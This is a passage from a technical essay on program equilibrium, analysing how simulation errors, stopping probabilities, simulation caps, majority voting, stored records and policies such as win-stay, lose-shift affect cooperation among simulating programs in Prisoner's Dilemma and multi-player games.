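Ada's program cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε + (1 − ε)β, and each time she gives up c and receives nothing. With β = 0.01, it cooperates in 6% of these games at ε = 0.05, 16% at ε = 0.1525 and 66% at the ceiling. How much this matters depends on how many opponents are DefectBots.

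Suppose a share s of opponents are DefectBots and the rest are copies of Ada's program. A higher ε increases cooperation with the copies and wastes more cooperation on the DefectBots. The best ε for the whole group of copies satisfies

(1 − λ)² = (1 − s)(b − c)α/[s·c(1 − β)], with ε = 1 − λ/κ.

| Share of DefectBots | Best common ε | Cooperation between copies | Average payoff | Average payoff at ε = 0.05 |
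|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.41 | 98.6% | 2.73 | 2.55 |
| 0.2 | 0.27 | 97.4% | 2.50 | 2.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 93.8% | 1.87 | 1.83 |
| 0.9 | 0.03 | 79.5% | 1.13 | 1.12 |

Even if half of all opponents always defect, the best ε is more than ten times the error rate. Ada loses at most 1 per game to a DefectBot, while an error between two copies can make both players lose cooperation worth 2 to each. If fewer than about 4% of opponents are DefectBots, the formula gives an ε above 0.66. Ada should still stay below the ceiling, because otherwise the copies' programmers would do better by submitting DefectBots.

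These figures assume that everyone who uses the program agrees on one ε. A player who chooses alone will pick a lower value, because part of the benefit of a higher ε goes to the other player. Ada's grounding also stops Ben's chains, but she alone bears the loss when she meets a DefectBot. Suppose each player may choose only ε, and a tenth of opponents are DefectBots. The value at which nobody gains by changing their own ε is then 0.24 instead of 0.41. With half DefectBots, it is 0.08 instead of 0.12. The loss from choosing separately is small in both cases, about 0.01 per game with a tenth DefectBots.

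Enough DefectBots also remove the incentive to switch to CooperateBot. At ε = 0.05, CooperateBot gains 0.25 against each grounded FairBot but loses 0.94 against each DefectBot, so switching stops being worthwhile when DefectBots make up about 21% of opponents. At ε = 0.10, this share is about 12%. If DefectBots become very rare, the ε that players choose individually rises towards the ceiling, which is the only equilibrium when there are no DefectBots.

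The best ε also changes with the error rate. With one DefectBot in ten opponents, the best common value is 0.13 if errors occur 0.1% of the time and 0.41 if they occur 1% of the time. At an error rate of 2.4%, it reaches the ceiling, which is about 0.65 at that rate. Beyond this, the ceiling determines the highest usable ε and falls as errors become more frequent. *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity* finds a similar pattern in a model where players take part in several repeated games at once and what happens in one game can affect how they act in another. Without this interference, plain tit for tat resists a single defector best. As interference increases, the most robust level of generosity rises and then falls.

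Ada can also lose PrudentBot's cooperation if she sets ε too high. PrudentBot cooperates only with programs that it can prove defect against DefectBot with probability at least θ, and her program meets this condition only if ε is at most 1 − θ. If Ada expects PrudentBots with θ = 0.9, she can't set ε above 0.10 and still get their cooperation. With 1% error rates and ε = 0.10, her program would cooperate with a copy of itself only 92.4% of the time, so she would have to give up either the 95% target or cooperation with PrudentBot.

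### A cap on the number of simulations

A practical program has limited time and memory, so it needs a limit on how many simulations it runs. With a cap of 100, a chain exceeds the cap if none of the first 101 runs stops, which has probability (1 − ε)^101. This is 0.6% at ε = 0.05 but 36% at ε = 0.01.

If Ada's program defects when it reaches the cap, two copies with ε = 0.01 cooperate at most 64% of the time even if every simulation is accurate. With error rates of 0.01 they cooperate 48% of the time, compared with 67% without a cap. To keep the chance of reaching a cap of N simulations below η, Ada needs

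ε ≥ 1 − η^(1/(N + 1)).

For a 1% chance and a cap of 100, this floor is 0.045. Errors require a higher floor of 0.1525 for 95% cooperation, so the cap makes no practical difference here. If each simulation takes a lot of compute, for example because the opponent is a large neural network, Ada may be able to run only ten. The floor from the cap is then 0.34, which is stricter than the floor from errors.

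The program could instead cooperate when it reaches the cap. A comment on *A failed solution to open-source game theory* proposes one way to do this, by giving every program a budget of computation steps, or "gas". A program that simulates another passes on part of its own budget, and the simulated program does the same. If the innermost program cooperates when its budget runs out, the cap acts as a forced stop. Two copies with ε = 0.01, a budget of 100 simulations and 1% error rates would cooperate 68% of the time, slightly more than without a cap, because the cap shortens their longest chains.

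But a program can use its budget to tell whether its run is real. If everyone knows that the real run starts with 100 simulations, Ben can submit a program that defects when it has the full budget and otherwise behaves like a grounded FairBot. Simulated copies of it always have less than the full budget, so Ada's program can't detect the defection by simulating it. At ε = 0.05, Ben would earn about 3.59 and Ada 0.14. Kovarik and colleagues found this problem with a fixed limit on simulations.

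Cooper and colleagues avoid this problem in their own programs by drawing the number of rounds at random at the start. A simulated program can determine how many rounds come before its own but not how many come after, so it can't work out whether it is being simulated. If Ada draws the budget from the same distribution as the depth of a chain, her program behaves like the grounded FairBot, except that the random stops are drawn in advance. A hard limit far out in the tail of that distribution can still reveal the real run, but only in the rare games that reach it.

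### When the defection rate stays proportional to the error rate

When two copies of the grounded FairBot play each other, each defects at most (1 − ε)/ε times as often as a single simulation produces a false defection. The defection rate is therefore at most a fixed multiple of the error rate, as long as ε stays above some fixed positive value while the error rate varies.

Without such a lower limit, the ratio of the defection rate to the error rate can become arbitrarily large as ε and the error rates approach zero. Suppose a programmer sets ε to the square root of the error rate, to keep it small but well above the error rate. With a 1% error rate, ε is 0.1 and two copies defect 7.6% of the time. With a 0.01% error rate, ε is 0.01 and they defect 0.97% of the time. Making errors a hundred times rarer therefore makes defections only about eight times rarer.

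Choosing the best ε against a fixed share of DefectBots has the same effect. When errors are rare, the best common ε is roughly proportional to the square root of α. When half the programs are DefectBots, it falls from 0.12 at a 1% error rate to 0.014 at 0.01%, and the defection rate between copies falls from 6.2% to 0.7%. Cooperation still approaches 100% as simulations improve, but if a programmer adjusts ε for the highest average payoff, the defection rate is no longer a fixed multiple of the error rate.

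A programmer can always get the fixed multiple, because when errors are rare, the ceiling on ε is close to 1 − c/b, which is above zero in every Prisoner's Dilemma of this kind. But the payoffs limit how small the multiple can be. At the ceiling, the multiple is about c/(b − c), which is one half in the standard example and 9 when a player gives up 9 for the other to gain 10.

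## Running or reading a simulation more than once

Raising ε shortens Ada's chains, but in the standard example it can't bring two copies above 99.5% cooperation, and it makes her lose more against every DefectBot. She can instead check each answer before acting on it. If her program misread a finished simulation, it can read the same output again with almost no extra computation. If the error happened inside the simulated run, the program has to run the simulation again, and the number of simulations can grow without limit. Cooper and colleagues study that growth but not the errors. The cooperation rates below follow from the formulas derived earlier.

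### Reading the same output again

Ben's simulated program returns a sentence, and Ada's program asks a language model whether the sentence means "cooperate" or "defect". The model is wrong 1% of the time for either meaning. If the answer is "defect", Ada's program asks again and defects only if the second answer is also "defect".

A false defection now takes two misreadings of the same output, so its rate falls from α to α². One misreading is enough for a false cooperation, so that rate rises from β to 1 − (1 − β)², or nearly 2β. With these rates, the formula for average defection gives 0.0001 × 0.95/0.069, or 0.14%. Ada could also take the majority of three readings, which is wrong with probability 3δ² − 2δ³, the chance that at least two of the readings are wrong. The table uses ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01.

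| Rule | False defection | False cooperation | Cooperates with a copy | Cooperates with DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reading | 1% | 1% | 86.2% | 6.0% |
| Defect only if two readings agree | 0.01% | 1.99% | 99.86% | 6.9% |
| Majority of three readings | 0.03% | 0.03% | 99.4% | 5.0% |

The two-reading rule is better between copies because it removes almost all false defection, and false cooperation does no harm there. The majority rule is better against DefectBot. When every opponent is either a copy or a DefectBot, the majority rule earns more on average once DefectBots make up about 31% of opponents.

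Neither rule needs many extra readings. Against a cooperating opponent, the two-reading rule requires a second reading after about 1% of simulations. The majority rule requires a third reading only when the first two disagree, which happens 2% of the time.

With symmetric errors, the two-reading rule leaves the reliability κ at exactly 1 − 2δ, so the upper limit on ε stays at 0.66. But Ben's gain from replacing a copy of Ada's program with CooperateBot falls from 0.25 to 0.0025, because a copy now hardly ever defects by mistake. Two grounded FairBots are therefore much closer to an equilibrium than before.

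All of this assumes that the two misreadings are independent. If half of all misreadings recur whenever the program rereads the same text, and the texts that cause them turn up independently at each level, two readings raise cooperation to 93%, not 99.86%. A second reader that works differently, such as another language model, would probably catch more of these errors than rereading with the same program.

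### Why running the opponent twice can go on forever

Rereading a simulation's output can't correct a slip or a crash, because the output itself is wrong. Ada's program has to run Ben's again. If it always runs Ben's program twice, and Ben's does the same with hers, the simulations multiply faster than the random stops can end them.

Cooper and colleagues calculate the chance of halting for a program that simulates two opponents, and the arithmetic is the same for a program that simulates one opponent twice. Let f(t) be the chance that everything below a run ends within t levels. A run that stops at once has nothing below it, so f(0) = ε. For larger t, the run either stops at once or starts two simulations, which must both end within t − 1 levels:

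f(t) = ε + (1 − ε) · f(t − 1)².

f(0) is at most ε/(1 − ε). If f(t − 1) is too, then f(t) is at most ε + ε²/(1 − ε), which equals ε/(1 − ε). So the chance of halting never exceeds this value, however long Ada waits. At ε = 0.05, that chance is about 5%, and in the other 95% of games her program never returns an answer.

More generally, they show that a program of this kind can fail to halt whenever each run starts more than one simulation on average. This still allows an occasional rerun. Ada's program could run Ben's once, run it again only if the answer is "defect", and defect only if both answers are "defect". When two copies with 1% error rates play each other, only about 1% of simulations lead to a rerun, so each run starts about 0.95 × 1.01 = 0.96 simulations on average. The programs halt with probability 1 and cooperate 99.99% of the time, and the mean number of simulations rises only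 from 19 to about 24.

However, this program halts reliably only if its simulations return "defect" less than ε/(1 − ε) of the time. DefectBot doesn't cause a problem, because it runs no simulations. But Ben could submit a program that simulates Ada's, ignores the result and defects. Nearly every simulation of Ben's program would lead to a rerun, so Ada's program would return an answer in only about 5% of games.

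### Drawing the depth first

Cooper and colleagues get the simulations to halt by controlling the list of random numbers that each simulated program receives as part of its input. Suppose ε is 0.05 and Ada's list begins 0.41, 0.77, 0.12, 0.03.

1. Her program looks for the first number below 0.05. Three numbers come before it, so the depth is 3.
2. It runs Ben's program three times, and gives each run the list without its first number: 0.77, 0.12, 0.03 and so on.
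3. Each of these runs finds a depth of 2. It runs Ada's program three times with the list 0.12, 0.03 and so on.
4. Each of those finds a depth of 1 and runs Ben's program three times with a list that begins 0.03.
5. These last runs find a depth of 0 and cooperate without simulating anyone.

The tree has 39 simulations, and every branch ends at the third level. With independent draws, one branch might have stopped immediately while another kept growing.

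But the programs have to handle their random numbers in compatible ways. Oesterheld told Filan that this is a drawback of the newer design that the original grounded FairBot doesn't have. Small differences cause few problems. If Ben's ε is lower than Ada's, for example, the tree still ends at the first number below both values. But if Ben's program gives each simulated copy of Ada's program a new list of random numbers, each copy gets a new stopping depth, and the simulations multiply as before.

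Ada also has to decide whether the three reruns should get the same random numbers. If the numbers differ, each rerun is a new sample of Ben's behaviour, and Cooper and colleagues use such samples to catch occasional cheating. In their example, Ada can keep $3 or send it to Ben, in which case it doubles to $6. Ben can then return $4 and keep $2, or keep all $6. Suppose Ben is greedy with probability q. If Ada simulates him once and sends the money if the simulated Ben is fair, he earns (1 − q)(2 + 4q) on average. This is $2.25 at q = 1/4, more than the $2 he gets by always being fair. If she simulates him twice with different numbers and sends the money only if both runs are fair, he earns (1 − q)²(2 + 4q) on average, which is never more than $2.

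A forgiving rule has the opposite effect. Suppose Ada's program in the Prisoner's Dilemma defects only if two reruns of Ben's program with different random numbers both defect. Even without errors, Ben then does best to defect at random about 18% of the time, because the two reruns rarely both defect. He gains 0.09, and Ada's payoff falls from 3 to 2.50. If Ada's program instead defects when at least two of three reruns defect, Ben does best to defect about 6% of the time, and Ada gets 2.82. Because the reruns use new random numbers, Ada's program can't distinguish Ben's deliberate defections from errors, so it usually forgives them.

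Giving every rerun the same list of random numbers avoids this. Ben's program makes its random choices from the list, so a deliberate defection appears in all three reruns, while a slip or a crash usually appears in only one. Ben's incentive to cooperate is the same as with a single simulation. He could get around this with a program that takes random numbers from somewhere else. In a setting where the players share a source of random numbers, Cooper and colleagues' program detects when a simulated program uses a private source. It then records a special symbol instead of that program's action, so that the other programs can punish it.

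### The cost of a tree and how storing results removes it

Running each simulation three times at every level produces 3 + 9 + … + 3^k simulations in a tree of depth k. When ε = 0.05, the mean depth is 19, and a tree of that depth contains about 1.7 billion simulations. At 10 milliseconds each, they would take about 200 days. The program halts with probability 1, but its expected running time is infinite if 3(1 − ε) is at least 1. This holds for every ε up to 2/3, which includes every ε below the ceiling in the standard example.

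Cooper and colleagues find the same problem in their own programs, which simulate every player at every earlier step. At depth T, these programs make at least 2^T simulations on average, and the expected running time is infinite if at least two players use an ε below 1/2. But most of these simulations are duplicates that run the same program with the same list. A machine that stores each result and reuses it needs at most nT simulations for n players, or 38 for two players at a depth of 19. The expected running time is then finite and grows only as a power of 1/ε, as long as each program's own calculations are fast.

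### A majority of three at every level

Leave the cost aside for a moment and suppose that every level really runs three independent simulations. Let x be the chance that a run one level down cooperates. With symmetric errors, each rerun gives "cooperate" with probability

y = x(1 − 2δ) + δ,

and at least two of the three do so with probability 3y² − 2y³. This is the new x for the next level up.

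Run 0 always cooperates, so x starts at 1. At δ = 0.01, y is 0.99 and the next x is 0.9997. One more level gives 0.99968, and x hardly changes at deeper levels. Each level adds a 1% error to every answer, but the vote removes nearly all of it before the next level.

To find out how large δ can be, look for values of y that stay the same from one level to the next:

y = δ + (1 − 2δ)(3y² − 2y³).

One solution is always y = 1/2. Dividing it out leaves (1 − 2δ)y² − (1 − 2δ)y + δ = 0, which has two different real solutions only if δ is below 1/6. The solutions are ½[1 ± √((1 − 6δ)/(1 − 2δ))], and cooperation settles at the upper one. If δ is 1/6 or more, only y = 1/2 remains, and the vote can't stop the decline towards a coin flip.

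| δ | One simulation per level, depth 20 | Majority of three, very deep trees |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 83.4% | 99.97% |
| 0.05 | 56.1% | 99.0% |
| 0.10 | 50.6% | 94.2% |
| 0.15 | 50.0% | 77.0% |
| 0.20 | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The threshold of 1/6 comes from the early theory of computing. In his 1952 lectures *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, published in 1956, von Neumann asked how to build a reliable machine from parts that sometimes fail. He treated error as "an essential part of the process" and not as an outside accident. One of his components takes three inputs and returns the value that appears at least twice. Sun (2025), in *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities*, derives the threshold from the equation above.

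In Sun's version the error happens after the vote, as a slip does, whereas a misreading affects each answer before the vote. In a long chain this difference matters only at the top. At δ = 0.01, Ada's real program cooperates 99.97% of the time if the errors are misreadings, but 98.97% of the time if they are slips, because its own last step can then go wrong too. Sun notes more generally that a circuit can't be more reliable than its final component.

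The threshold also depends on the direction of the errors. If the only errors are false defections, a majority of three sustains cooperation only up to α = 1/9, and above that rate cooperation in deep trees falls to zero. For crashes, defecting only if all three reruns give "defect" works better, and sustains some cooperation up to a crash rate of 2/3.

More reruns raise the threshold. Sun's formula for larger majorities gives about 23% for five inputs and 27% for seven. Sun also explains a limit by Evans and Schulman that covers every way of combining inputs, not only majorities. With three inputs and an error rate above about 21%, the innermost answer's influence on the real run fades away with depth. An odd number of inputs also rules out ties. With two answers, a program needs a rule that favours one action when they disagree, and *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates* (2007)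 points out that majority gates with an even number of inputs can't be balanced.

Ada could save work by voting only once, at the top. Her program would run Ben's three times against the plain grounded FairBot, so that each run starts a single chain, and take the majority. She would cooperate 95% of the time at ε = 0.05 but only 74% at ε = 0.01. According to *Reliable computation from contextual correlations* (2017), repeating a computation and taking a majority makes errors exponentially rarer if the computation is already reliable. A long chain of single simulations isn't reliable, since its answer is close to a coin flip. Von Neumann's design corrects errors along the way by alternating computing and error-correcting stages, which *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023) calls the hallmark of his construction. Voting only at the top would also let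 Ben submit a program that cooperates with the plain grounded FairBot and defects against Ada's.

The scheme still works if only one program takes a majority vote. If Ada's program takes a majority of three simulations and Ben's plain grounded FairBot simulates hers once, two errors can occur between one vote and the next. At δ = 0.01, Ada's program still cooperates at least 99.87% of the time at any depth, and Ben's at least 98.9%. But the highest error rate at which the scheme works falls from 16.7% when both programs vote to about 9.2%.

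### One stored answer reused by every run

Storing results removes the benefit of voting. Ada's three reruns have the same program and the same list, so a machine that stores results runs the simulation once and returns the stored answer the other two times. If that run slipped, all three votes are the same wrong answer. Cooperation falls back to 86.2% at ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, although the code still appears to take a majority of three.

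The machine therefore has to keep three separately computed answers for every step, and each run in the next step must read all three and take the majority. A chain of depth k needs 3k simulations, which is 57 on average at ε = 0.05. The three runs of a step can happen in parallel, so the answer needn't take longer than with a single chain.

How well this works depends on where the errors arise. If they arise when a run reads the stored answers, each of the three runs errs independently. A new answer is wrong only if at least two of its three readings fail, which has probability about 3δ². The probability that at least two of the three new answers are wrong is about 3 × (3δ²)² = 27δ⁴, or about 3 in 10 million at δ = 0.01.

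A step can also lose the majority in a more common way. One of the three stored answers is wrong with probability about 9δ². Each run in the next step then needs only one more misreading to go wrong, and two of the runs do so with probability about 12δ². This adds 108δ⁴, for a total of about 135δ⁴ per step. Errors therefore accumulate with depth again, unlike in the full tree, but at δ = 0.01 the rate is only slightly more than one in a million per step. Two copies with ε = 0.05 cooperate 99.97% of the time.

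If the errors arise inside the runs, the stored answers are wrong, and every run above them reads the same wrong answers. At each step, two of the three answers are wrong with probability about 3δ², and then every run at the next step is wrong too. At ε = 0.05, cooperation is 99.4%, not counting an error by the real run. This is the same rate as for a majority of three readings of a single output, because in both cases all runs at a level use the same vote.

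Faulty storage has the same effect as a slip. Gács (1986) warns that information stored anywhere during a computation decays, so a machine has to maintain it actively. Ada's program could do this by comparing the three stored answers from time to time and correcting any that differs from the other two.

Ada can also store five answers per step. At least three must then be wrong for the majority to be wrong, which happens with probability about 10δ³, and cooperation at ε = 0.05 rises to 99.98%. The extra copies matter most if she wants a very small ε, for example to lose less against DefectBots. At ε = 0.001, a single chain with 1% errors cooperates 52% of the time. Storing three answers per step raises this to 81%, and storing five raises it to 99% but takes about 5,000 simulations per game on average.

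## Programs that remember a history or face several opponents

The grounded FairBot reacts only to the answer from the run directly below it. A program that draws its depth at the start and stores its results can react to both players' answers at every earlier step. This memory lets programs sustain many outcomes that copying can't and handle more than one opponent. But old errors also stay in the record, so their effect depends on the rule a program uses to turn the record into an action.

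### Reacting to the whole record

Cooper and colleagues generalise the grounded FairBot. Their program draws a number of earlier steps, simulates every player, including itself, at each of them, and passes the list of actions to a policy. The policy can be any computable rule for choosing the next action.

One example is a milder version of the trust game in which Ada can keep $3 or send it to Ben doubled. A greedy Ben returns $2 of the $6 instead of nothing, and a generous one still returns $4. In one equilibrium, Ada always sends the money and Ben is greedy about half the time, so each gets about $3. Ben's program is generous at odd steps and greedy at even ones, and Ada's keeps the money if Ben was greedy at the last step and that step was odd. The original grounded programs can't sustain this equilibrium because they receive Ben's last action but not its step number. The schedule also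 makes a new error possible. If Ada's program miscounts the steps by one, it punishes Ben for being greedy at even steps, which the schedule allows, and doesn't punish him for being greedy at odd ones.

### What the folk theorems promise

Under a folk theorem for repeated games, players can sustain almost any outcome in equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than the others could limit them to. Cooper and colleagues prove such a theorem for their programs when all players share a source of random numbers and ε is small enough. Sharing the source means that all the programs draw the same step and see the same record. Without a common source, each programmer could put a random seed in their program, and the programs could combine the seeds into one list of random numbers. But finite seeds can produce only finitely many lists, so there is a highest possible step, and a program that detected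 it had reached that step could safely defect.

The general theorem fails without shared random numbers, as Cooper and colleagues show with a game in which three pirates split 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. If some defect, the first two defectors in numerical order get 14 each and everyone else gets nothing. A pirate can also hire a lawyer, and if two pirates do, the lawyer enforces a split of 9 each. With a shared source, the pirates can cooperate fully in equilibrium for any ε up to 1/5, because the other two notice a defection together and both hire lawyers. With separate sources, the first pirate can defect with probability 3/4, making the same choice at every simulated step. Each of the others then notices with probability at most 3/4, independently, so both hire lawyers at most 9/16 of the time, and she earns 10.75 on average. Even if the others respond by defecting,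 she earns about 10.66. Cooper and colleagues also prove that, without a shared source, no program that learns about its opponents only by simulating them can secure full cooperation in this game.

The standard Prisoner's Dilemma avoids the problem because each payoff is the sum of a part that depends on the player's own action and a part that depends on the other player's. It therefore doesn't matter whether the two programs punish in the same game. For such games, Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem that doesn't require shared random numbers.

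All these theorems assume that running a program returns exactly what the program outputs. The papers call the programs robust, but the robustness is to differences in how opponents write their code. Oesterheld told Filan that even this robustness is an intuitive notion, which the papers don't formalize as a solution concept.

### Defecting for good after one defection

The proof of the theorem with shared random numbers uses grim trigger, a strategy of permanent punishment that a program can't carry out if it sees only one earlier answer. Kovarik and colleagues use the same strategy to explain how their simulation device supports cooperation. Without errors the punishment never happens, so its harshness doesn't lower the players' payoffs.

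Suppose two copies of such a program play the Prisoner's Dilemma, and each reading of a stored "cooperate" has an α chance of becoming "defect". At depth k, Ada's real run reads k earlier moves by Ben and cooperates only if it takes all of them as "cooperate". Even if nothing else goes wrong, this has probability (1 − α)^k. Averaging over depths gives an upper limit on her chance of cooperating:

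ε/(1 − (1 − ε)(1 − α)) = ε/(ε + α − εα).

With α = 0.01, the limit is 84% at ε = 0.05 and 50% at ε = 0.01. The grounded FairBot reaches exactly these figures when false defections are its only errors.

The true rate can be much lower because the simulated runs also read the record. If every run reads all its opponent's earlier moves afresh, a chain of depth 20 depends on 381 readings, and a false defection in any of them makes the real run defect. With α = 0.01 and no false cooperation, Ada's program cooperates 2% of the time at depth 20. At ε = 0.05, it cooperates about 38% of the time on average, compared with 84% for the grounded FairBot.

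How much permanent punishment lowers payoffs depends on the game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual punishment cuts both payoffs from 3 to 1. The pirates who answer any deviation by hiring lawyers would still get 9 pieces each if every game ended in a false alarm. Cooper and colleagues note that their proof doesn't need permanent punishment, only punishment that lasts long enough to cancel the gain from deviating.

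### Win-stay, lose-shift

Win-stay, lose-shift punishes for a much shorter time. In the version given in *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* (2010), the player cooperates at first, then repeats its last move after either of the two higher payoffs (4 or 3 in the standard example) and switches after either of the two lower ones (1 or 0). It therefore cooperates whenever both players made the same move in the previous step. According to the review *Evolutionary games on graphs*, Nowak and Sigmund showed in 1993 that this strategy beats tit for tat in a noisy environment.

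The next table follows one mistake. At step 6, Ada's program misreads Ben's last "cooperate" as "defect". Each pair lists Ada's action first.

| Step | Both use win-stay, lose-shift | Both use tit for tat |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | C, C | C, C |
| 6 | D, C | D, C |
| 7 | D, D | C, D |
| 8 | C, C | D, C |
| 9 | C, C | C, D |

With win-stay, lose-shift, both programs defect at step 7 because their last actions differed. At step 8 both cooperate because their last actions matched. The tit-for-tat players keep alternating.

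Ada's defection rate follows from the table. Suppose each program reads its own last action correctly but misreads the other's with probability δ, whether that action was cooperation or defection. Ada's real run defects if it misreads the other program's action at the step below, which has probability δ. It also defects if exactly one of the two programs misread at the step below, because their actions then differed. This has probability about 2δ. Earlier errors don't matter because both runs at the step below were given the same record, so an earlier error changes both actions and leaves them matching. The defection rate is therefore about 3δ, whatever ε is.

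At any depth of 2 or more, exactly three readings can affect her action, so she cooperates with probability 1/2 + (1 − 2δ)³/2. This equals the grounded FairBot's probability of cooperating at depth 3, and is 97.1% for δ = 0.01. The first move has no lasting effect, so grounding is needed here only to end the simulations.

The punishment lasts only one step, so it deters Ben only if cooperation is valuable enough. If his program defects once and then returns to the rule, he gains c at that step. At the next step both programs defect, and he gets c instead of b. That step carries 1 − ε times the weight of the first, because chains reach it that much less often. Defecting once doesn't pay if

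c ≤ (1 − ε)(b − c).

For small ε, this means b must be at least about 2c, while the grounded FairBot needs b only slightly larger than c. With symmetric errors, the right-hand side is also multiplied by (1 − 2δ)², since two readings must be correct for the punishment to follow. In the standard example with δ = 0.01, ε can then be at most 0.48, compared with 0.66 for the grounded FairBot.

Win-stay, lose-shift also does badly against DefectBot. As *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma on a Cycle* (2011) explains, a player who uses it against an unconditional defector defects, gets a low payoff, switches to cooperation, gets an even lower payoff, and switches back, repeating this forever. Ada's program cooperates whenever its chain has even depth, so it cooperates with DefectBot 51% of the time at ε = 0.05. A grounded FairBot with ε = 0.26 cooperates with its copies as often as Ada's program does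 with its own, 97.3% of the time, but cooperates with DefectBot only 27% of the time.

Ada would choose win-stay, lose-shift mainly because of how Ben responds to it. The next table shows what Ben earns in the standard example, with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01.

| Ben submits | Ada uses the grounded FairBot | Ada uses win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of Ada's program | 2.72 | 2.95 |
| CooperateBot | 2.97 | 2.59 |
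| DefectBot | 1.18 | 2.54 |

If Ada's program plays win-stay, lose-shift, Ben does worse with CooperateBot than with a copy of her program, because after one mistaken defection against CooperateBot, Ada's program gets a payoff of 4 and keeps defecting. Two copies therefore form an exact equilibrium, and CooperateBot can't spread. Against the grounded FairBot, CooperateBot is a better reply than a copy, but raising ε to 0.26 leaves Ben a gain of only 0.03 from switching to it. The advantage of win-stay, lose-shift is therefore small unless many programmers gradually drift towards better replies.

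### The runs in a chain must read the same stored moves

The recovery at step 8 works because both programs react to the same two actions. If the machine instead stored nothing, every run would simulate both players at the step below again, with new errors. Ada's run at step 8 would then compare an action of hers and an action of Ben's from two separately computed histories. An error in one history would no longer change both actions, so it would no longer cancel out.

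Let x(k) be the difference between the chances that a run at depth k cooperates and defects. If the errors are independent, then

x(k) = (1 − 2δ) · x(k − 1)², which gives x(k) = (1 − 2δ)^(2^k − 1).

The exponent roughly doubles with every level. At δ = 0.01, the chance of cooperating is 97.1% at depth 2, 77% at depth 5 and 50% at depth 10.

| Policy, with δ = 0.01 | With a copy, ε = 0.05 | With a copy, ε = 0.01 |
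|---|---|---|
| Grounded FairBot | 86.2% | 66.8% |
| Permanent punishment | at most 84.0% | at most 50.3% |
| Win-stay, lose-shift, stored record | 97.3% | 97.1% |
| Win-stay, lose-shift, recomputed record | 62.0% | 52.6% |

Storing one answer per program and step therefore makes this policy work, although it removed the benefit of a majority vote in the previous section. Each machine needs a single record for all the runs in its own chain, but Ada and Ben don't need to share a record.

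Zagorsky and colleagues observe that win-stay, lose-shift doesn't return to mutual cooperation after a mistake in the alternating Prisoner's Dilemma, where players take turns. If Ada defects by mistake, Ben sees two different actions and defects. Ada then sees two defections and cooperates, Ben sees two different actions and defects, and Ada does the same. The players then keep repeating two defections followed by one cooperation. A program would play this alternating version if it built only a single chain of simulations, as the grounded FairBot does, and compared the last two answers in it.

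### Three players

A grounded FairBot that simulates two opponents causes the same runaway growth as one that reruns a single opponent. Cooper and colleagues show that simulating one opponent is sometimes enough. In their three-player dilemma, each player who cooperates gives 1 to every player, including themselves, and each player who defects keeps 2. If all cooperate, each gets 3, and if all defect, each gets 2. Their program cooperates with probability ε and otherwise simulates one of the other two players, chosen at random, and copies the result.

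Errors add up as they do with two players. Each run still starts at most one simulation, and every simulated program is another copy, so the recursion for p doesn't change. At ε = 0.05 and error rates of 0.01, each program defects 13.8% of the time.

The incentive to cooperate is weaker. Suppose Ben's program defects with probability q, and let d be the resulting chance that Ada's does, which by symmetry is also the chance for the third player, Dana. Without errors,

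d = (1 − ε)(q + d)/2,

because Dana's program simulates Ben half the time and Ada the other half. So d = q(1 − ε)/(1 + ε). Ben gains q by defecting and loses 2d, so cooperation is an equilibrium only for ε up to 1/3. That is the published result. With errors, d rises by λ/(2 − λ) for each unit of q, and Ben has a reason to cooperate only if 2λ/(2 − λ) is at least 1. So λ must be at least 2/3, and at error rates of 0.01 the ceiling on ε is 0.32. At that ceiling, copies cooperate 98% of the time.

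Part of this strictness comes from the payoffs. To isolate the effect of the number of players, suppose cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises each of the two others' by 1.5, so the total benefit is the same as in the standard example. The ceiling is then 0.49, compared with 0.66 for two players, because each observer looks directly at Ben only half the time.

Cooper and colleagues mention another scheme, in which Ada always simulates Ben, Ben simulates Dana, and Dana simulates Ada. If Ben defects, Ada responds with strength λ. Dana sees the defection only through Ada, so she responds with strength λ². The condition in the published dilemma becomes λ + λ² ≥ 1, which allows ε up to 0.37 at error rates of 0.01. Errors accumulate at the same rate as before, so the players can raise ε somewhat, but they must agree in advance on who simulates whom.

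### Punishing the right player

In the three-player dilemma, nobody needs to know who defected first, because defecting punishes everyone. Cooper and colleagues construct a game in which someone does need to know. Ben and Dana can each cooperate, which gives 3 to all three players, or defect, which gives 8 to the defector alone. Ada can do nothing, or take 3 from one of them and give it to the other. If Ben defects, he gains 5. Ben loses 3 if Dana defects in response and another 3 if Ada punishes him, so both are needed to deter him.

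If Ada's program simulates one randomly chosen player and finds that Ben defects, it can't determine whether he defected first or was punishing Dana for defecting in a deeper simulation. Cooper and colleagues prove that no such scheme supports cooperation. If the programs have access to the whole record, Ada's can punish whoever defected first, and cooperation is an equilibrium for ε below 1/6.

A wrong reading does more damage here than in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose Ben defects only at step 4 and Dana punishes him at step 5. If Ada's program misreads step 4, it treats Dana as the first defector and transfers 3 from Dana to Ben, so Ben gains 3 instead of losing 3. At ε = 0.05, the punishments still deter Ben if Ada's program fails to punish anyone up to 25% of the times it should punish him. If it punishes Dana instead, they deter him only if this happens at most 12% of the time.

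False defections hurt innocent players in a similar way. If the stored record wrongly shows that Ben defected, the policies that Cooper and colleagues use for this game make Ada punish him and make both Ben and Dana defect from then on. The payoffs change from 6 each to 0 for Ada, 5 for Ben and 11 for Dana. Dana gains 5 from the error, so she would have a reason to cause one. Such errors are also more frequent with two opponents, because Ada's real run must read two players' moves at every step. With α = 0.01 and ε = 0.05, it reads the whole record without a false defection at most 73% of the time.

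### Devices that simulate the players together

Some designs move part of the work from the programs to a shared device. In recursive joint simulation, a device keeps a list of both agents' actions, starting from the innermost simulation, and shows it to both agents at each level. Kovarik and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to a repeated game, so the folk theorem applies. Some of the possible equilibria are unfair, such as one in which an agent must accept exploitation whenever the number of simulations is divisible by 10. Kovarik and colleagues expect players to use the device only if each expects to gain from it.

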